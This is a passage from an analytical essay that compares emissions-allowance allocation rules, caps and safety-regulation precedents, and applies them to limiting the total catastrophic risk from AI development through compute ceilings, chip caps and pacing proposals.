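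The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption is worth the same. With a risk aversion of 2, the value of extra consumption falls fast enough that even infinite consumption is worth only a limited amount. The first two rows of this table are Jones's results, and the other two follow from his formula.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Years of AI use (log utility) | Total risk accepted | Years of AI use (risk aversion of 2) | Total risk accepted |
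|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 0.25% | 340 | 57% | 18 | 4% |

Under log utility, society accepts a larger total risk each time the yearly risk halves, because safer AI is worth using for much longer. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the accepted total approaches 63 percent. The 340 years of growth at 10 percent are absurd, which is a reason to doubt log utility at this scale. With a risk aversion of 2, the accepted total stays around 4 or 5 percent. Jones adds that people could reasonably accept much more risk if AI also extended their lives.

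In his model, the people who choose how much AI to use also bear all the risk. A developer that earns an allowance for each unit bears only a tiny part of that risk, so the subsidy could push AI use beyond what even log utility would justify.

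## Which allocation rules keep the total from rising?

Under a benchmark, the total can rise because output would have grown anyway and because the subsidy increases output further. Some remedies address the underlying growth, others address the subsidy, and a few address both. This table compares them for an industry whose output grows fivefold.

| Rule | What one more unit of output earns | Total allowances after the growth |
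|---|---|---|
| Benchmark stays the same | The benchmark | 5 times as many |
| Benchmark falls by 80% | The new, lower benchmark | Unchanged |
| Allowances follow past output | Nothing | Unchanged |
| Fixed budget, shared by current output | Somewhat less than the average allocation per unit | Unchanged |
| Benchmark, with a ceiling on the total | The benchmark, until the ceiling binds | No more than the ceiling |
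| Benchmark, with a charge on buyers | The benchmark, which the charge cancels | 5 times as many |

### Lowering the benchmark as output grows

If output grows by a factor g in a year, the regulator has to cut the benchmark by

required cut = 1 − 1/g

to hold the total. Growth of 3 percent requires a cut of 2.9 percent, and fivefold growth requires 80 percent. China's draft plan would have cut the power-sector benchmark by 0.35 percent in 2025, which offsets output growth of 0.35 percent. The final plan keeps free allocation by intensity at the policy strength of earlier years, according to Lexis China's *MEE Releases Allowance Allocation Plan for National Carbon Market* (2026).

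Changes in measurement can hide cuts that small. *The Transition from an Intensity to an Absolute Emissions Cap* (Duan 2023) reports that benchmarks in China's carbon market for 2019–2020 and 2021–2022 differed by as much as 6 or 7 percent, mainly because more plants had replaced default values with their own measurements.

The regulator also has to know g in advance. Suppose it divides the budget by last year's output to get this year's benchmark. It then hands out

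budget × this year's output ÷ last year's output

If a regulator sets each year's benchmark by dividing the budget by the previous year's output, allocation exceeds the budget whenever output grows. With 3 percent annual growth, the excess is 3 percent. If output grows fivefold every year, the rule allocates five times the budget each year, even though it cuts the benchmark by 80 percent each time. Using forecast output would do better, but a regulator that expects fourfold growth and gets fivefold would still allocate 25 percent more than the budget.

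### Basing allowances on past output

Holland and colleagues analyze a fuel standard that divides today's emissions by output in some past year. This is a form of fixed allocation, so the price of each fuel settles at

p = MC + te

If a fuel standard divides emissions by past output instead of current output, both gasoline and ethanol are charged for all their carbon, and any binding standard lowers emissions. Producers can meet any standard of this kind by making less fuel. An ordinary fuel standard can't be set below the carbon intensity of the cleanest fuel, because no mix of fuels would meet a lower limit.

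The difficulty is choosing the base year, which fixes each firm's allowances for the life of the program. Holland and colleagues expect fights over this choice and note that firms that anticipate it may overproduce to raise their base. A firm that planned to close anyway would receive a windfall.

These problems would be worse in AI. When a developer's compute grows fivefold a year, moving the base year one year later increases its allocation fivefold relative to that of a developer whose compute stayed flat. A startup founded after the base year would get nothing and have to buy allowances from its established competitors. A regulator could reserve some of the budget for newcomers, as the EU does in its carbon market. Setting aside 30 of 300 allowances would leave the total at 300.

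Updating the base makes allocation less contentious but brings back the subsidy. With a five-year rolling average, a unit made today raises each of the next five allocations by a fifth of the benchmark. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those increases are worth 76 percent of the full subsidy. In the fuel example, where ethanol's intensity is 0.75 and the standard is 0.875, this reduction is just enough to turn ethanol's subsidy into a small tax. Moving the five-year window back by another five years leaves 47 percent of the full subsidy. But if firms expect the allowance price to rise by 10 percent a year, the price increases offset the discounting and the whole subsidy returns.

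A rolling average wouldn't hold the total in AI either. Its allocations would lag behind output, but they would still grow fivefold a year.

Holland and colleagues also consider giving each firm a fixed proportion of what its *rivals* currently produce. Developers A and B, with 100 and 50 units of compute, would have proportions of two thirds and one third. At a benchmark of 2, A would get 200 allowances and B 100, as before. If A doubled its compute, its allocation would stay at 200, so it would gain no allowances by growing. But B's allocation would rise to 200, because it depends on A's output. The total would rise from 300 to 400, with the extra allowances going to B, the riskier developer.

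Holland and colleagues see a flexible total as an advantage because it lets emissions rise when demand is high. They also show that the subsidy returns if the regulator updates the proportions from last year's output. The subsidy then grows with the rivals' output. If their output grew fivefold, an extra unit this year would earn about 4.5 times the benchmark next year, after discounting.

### Sharing a fixed budget by current output

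A regulator can fix the budget first and divide it in proportion to output:

firm's allowances = budget × own output ÷ total output

The total then holds whatever happens to output, and a newcomer gets a share as soon as it produces. But growing still pays. One more unit brings the firm

budget × (1 − own share) ÷ total output

With a budget of 300, A earns two thirds of an allowance for another unit of compute and B earns one and a third.

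| | A's compute | B's compute | A's allowances | B's allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| A doubles | 200 | 50 | 240 | 60 |
| Both double | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

If A doubles its compute, it takes 40 allowances from B, even though B has changed nothing. If B then doubles too, both have their original allowances again but have paid for twice as much compute. Each has a reason to grow whatever the other does.

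The rule makes it less profitable to run pointless calculations. Under a benchmark of 2, each wasted unit of compute earned A $1.2 million and cost $1 million. Under the shared budget, it earns A $400,000 at the same allowance price. Waste would become profitable again if the allowance price rose above $1.5 million for A, or $750,000 for B. The price could easily rise that high if the budget stays fixed while demand multiplies.

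### China's planned caps

In August 2025 China's leadership announced that sectors with fairly stable emissions would move to absolute caps, starting as early as 2027. Under these caps, firms will no longer automatically get more allowances for producing more, according to ICAP's *China issues landmark guidelines to transition to absolute cap and expand scope*. By 2030 the government wants a cap-and-trade system that combines free allocation with auctions.

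*全国碳排放交易量累计突破10亿吨大关* (蒋 and 李, 2026) reports that Li Gao, the vice minister of ecology and environment, confirmed at a press conference on 21 October 2026 that caps will come first where total emissions are relatively stable. It also reports that the ministry aims to cut emissions per unit of product in the covered industries by about 3 percent. Starting with stable sectors is politically sensible, but it puts the first caps where they have the least growth to restrain. Sectors that are still expanding will stay under intensity rules for longer. LSEG's *H1 2026 China ETS Supply, Demand & Price Update* (2026) also forecasts that only some sectors will switch to caps from 2027.

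How China divides a capped total among firms will matter as much as the size of the cap. The list of firms covered in 2027 includes 100 aluminium smelting companies, according to 每日经济新闻's *全国碳市场2027年度重点排放单位名录公布 共纳入3746家* (2026). If they were all the same size and shared a cap in proportion to current output, a firm that made an extra tonne of metal would still receive 99 percent of the average allocation per tonne.

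The subsidy per unit of output could also grow. Allowances closed at 98 yuan a tonne on 20 October (최, *중 탄소배출권 거래량 10억t 돌파, 2027년 유화분야로 확대*), and LSEG forecasts about 160 yuan by 2030. At a benchmark of 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, this price increase would raise a power plant's subsidy from 78 to 128 yuan per megawatt-hour. Auctioning more of the allowances would reduce the subsidy.

Duan proposes a transition for 2026 to 2030 in which two limits apply and the tighter one binds. Officials add up the allowances that firms would receive under the benchmarks and compare the sum with an absolute "control cap". If the sum is higher, they scale it down:

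total = the smaller of (benchmark × output) and (control cap)

The earlier steel industry, with a benchmark of 1.8 and a cap of 50,000 allowances, would work like this:

| Steel output (tonnes) | Allowances under the benchmark | Total issued | Allowances per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 1.80 |
| 25,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 1.80 |
| 30,000 | 54,000 | 50,000 | 1.67 |
| 40,000 | 72,000 | 50,000 | 1.25 |

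In a slump the total shrinks with production, so spare allowances don't build up in the market. In a boom the total stops rising at 50,000, but the full output subsidy remains until it reaches that limit.

Some of China's regional pilot markets already use a control cap. Duan would build the national cap by adding up sector caps, because sector forecasts are more reliable than national ones. He would derive it directly from the national climate target after 2030. He thinks introducing a cap matters more than making it strict at first, since governments find it easier to tighten an absolute cap than to introduce one.

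A loose initial ceiling would matter even less for AI. If total risk grew as fast as training compute, a ceiling set at ten times today's level would bind in less than a year and a half.

Duan's objections to moving faster are specific to China. Grid planners tell many power plants how much to generate, and the plants can't pass on their costs, so a badly designed cap could disrupt the electricity supply. He suggests safety valves for shortages, including reserved allowances and sales at a fixed price. Under a risk budget, a reserve set aside from within the cap does not raise the total, but selling extra allowances at a fixed price can raise it without limit.

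### Charging buyers

A government could instead keep the benchmark and add a charge on the product equal to the implicit output subsidy. Holland and colleagues show that a fuel standard combined with such a fuel tax can reach the efficient outcome, provided the allowance price equals the harm done by a tonne of carbon.

In the example industry, a charge of $40 per unit would bring emissions down to 44 tonnes, the same as under the fixed allocation.

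The charge is attractive because it can also apply to imports. A Canadian builder would pay $157, the amount of the subsidy, on every tonne of steel, Canadian or foreign, while the Canadian mill kept its allowances. Buyers would have a reason to use less steel but no reason to switch to a foreign supplier.

For AI, the charge would be $1.2 million per unit of compute under A's benchmark, which is more than the compute costs. Charging for users would be awkward because many pay nothing, so the developer would be billed instead. More importantly, a charge removes the rebound but doesn't stop growth in demand from raising the total. If buyers in the example industry wanted 20 more units at every price, emissions would rise from 44 tonnes to 60.

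### How safety regulators met the same problem

Chemical plants, reactors and aircraft all have limits on accidents per unit, and in each case someone had to ask what happens to the total number of accidents as the number of units grows.

In the 1990s Han Vrijling, a civil engineer at Delft University of Technology, and his colleagues worked out a Dutch answer that starts from a national total. The number of deaths a year from an activity, N, has an average E(N) and a standard deviation σ(N), which measures how far a bad year can depart from the average. Their condition is

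E(N) + 3σ(N) < 100β

The figure of 100 suits a country the size of the Netherlands. The policy factor β is about 0.01 for dangers that people neither choose nor benefit from, and reaches 100 for activities such as mountaineering.

To get a limit for each site, suppose there are n independent installations and each has a yearly probability p of an accident that kills D people. For rare accidents, the average is tiny compared with the standard deviation, which is about D√(np). The condition becomes

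p < (100β ÷ 3D)² ÷ n

The rule divides the permitted national probability by n, the number of installations. When n doubles, the permitted probability at each installation halves, and the national probability stays the same.

| Installations | Yearly limit for each, for an accident killing 100 | National probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 10,000 |

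These figures use a β of 0.03. The first row matches the Dutch government's limit for chemical sites, but the government applied the same limit to each site regardless of how many there were.

Vrijling's rule requires existing plants to become safer each time a new one opens, and it gives a small plant the same limit as a large one. Firms can also manipulate the count that the total is divided by. If five AI developers shared a budget equally, one could raise its share from a fifth to a third by splitting into two companies.

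The squared D makes the method extremely strict about mass deaths. If the constant is scaled up from the Dutch population to the world's and β stays at 0.03, the method permits a yearly probability of about 4 in a quadrillion for an accident that kills everyone. Vrijling's group didn't design the formula for extinction, but it is far stricter about large accidents than a ceiling of 1 percent a month.

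Nuclear regulators state their goals per reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986 that compare the risk to people living near a plant with their other risks, and its staff use one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years as a working target. At exactly that rate, a hundred reactors would average one case a century. Four hundred would average one every 25 years, with about a 70 percent chance of at least one within 30 years. An international advisory group asked new plants to be ten times safer, which would let the fleet grow tenfold without raising the total risk.

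A limit per reactor makes sense when the aim is to protect the neighbours, because few people live near more than one plant. It works less well for AI, where a catastrophe caused by any developer could affect everyone.

Aviation regulators set their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours by dividing a total among possible failures, not among flights. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each one a hundredth of the accident rate from aircraft systems.

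In 1997 a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore warned, citing Boeing, that traffic growth would lead to an airliner crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015 if the accident rate stayed constant. The commission asked for a fivefold cut in the US fatal accident rate within ten years. A joint government and industry team later reported that it had reduced the fatality risk in US commercial aviation by 83 percent in about that time.

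Aviation's fivefold cut over ten years, about 15 percent a year, is the best precedent for a falling benchmark. The task would be much harder in AI. If AI output grew fivefold each year, keeping the total from rising would require the whole cut every year. Aviation also had decades of accident investigations to learn from.

### Absolute limits on AI

Several proposals would limit AI development directly. They differ in what they would count and who could check it.

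| Limit | What it measures | Who could enforce it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on compute per training run | FLOPs in each run | Governments that inspect large data centers | Better algorithms do more with the same compute |
| Cap on chip production | Chips leaving factories | The few countries that host advanced chipmakers | It leaves existing chips in use |
| Ceiling on each company's estimated risk | Assessors' probabilities | A national regulator | The estimates are judgments, and the total depends on the number of companies |
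| Coordinated pace | No agreed unit so far | Developers themselves, or governments by treaty | Developers who don't join can catch up |

The strictest ceiling proposed in detail is in a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOPs and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A coalition led by the United States and China would gather chips into monitored data centers. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary, for Grok 4, used about 500 times as much compute as the ceiling would allow.

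A ceiling on compute per training run is itself a limit per unit, since it doesn't restrict the number of runs. This matters less if the danger comes mainly from the most capable model, because the ceiling limits the compute used to train every model. Algorithmic progress is a larger weakness. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 under the ceiling after about three and a half years. With a threefold annual fall it would take nearly six years, and with a sixtyfold fall about 18 months.

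In *Time* in 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on training compute that falls as algorithms improve. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the ceiling would have to fall by 83 percent a year, a pace similar to that of the falling benchmark. MIRI's draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient, but such research is much harder to inspect than a data center.

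In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), AI researcher Sara Hooker objects to compute thresholds in general, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. If so, a ceiling would stop some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Supporters can reply that a low enough ceiling leaves a wide margin for error, but a lower ceiling also rules out more useful AI.

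Capping chip production, as in the AI Futures Project's international plan, would come closest to an absolute cap on compute. It would work slowly, because the chips that companies already own would keep running, and it would not limit improvements in algorithms. AI researcher Nora Belrose warns in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that if hardware keeps improving while training is paused, capabilities could jump when the pause ends. A cap on chip production should weaken that objection, because it would slow the hardware buildup she worries about.

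The AI Futures Project's ceiling on risk would measure the right quantity but use the worst instrument to control it. Dividing a fixed total by the number of companies, as Vrijling does, would fix one defect, which is that total risk can rise as companies join. If three companies each had a ceiling of 1 percent a month, five companies would each need a ceiling of 0.6 percent to keep the total the same. The regulator would have to lower everyone's ceiling whenever a new company reached the frontier, and the existing companies would no doubt lobby against the newcomer.

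The 2026 calls to pace development are less specific and don't set a number. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported. Companies that promise to slow down can also change their minds, as Anthropic did with its earlier promise to pause.

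If the danger comes from each advance, a slower pace lowers the total risk only through what happens in the extra time. Suppose developers could reach a given level of capability in 18 months at a hazard of 3 percent a month, or in 36 months at 1.5 percent. The chance of catastrophe is 42 percent either way. But if safety research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard each month, the rate in Gan's scenario, the risk is about 25 percent on the fast path and about 16 percent on the slow one.
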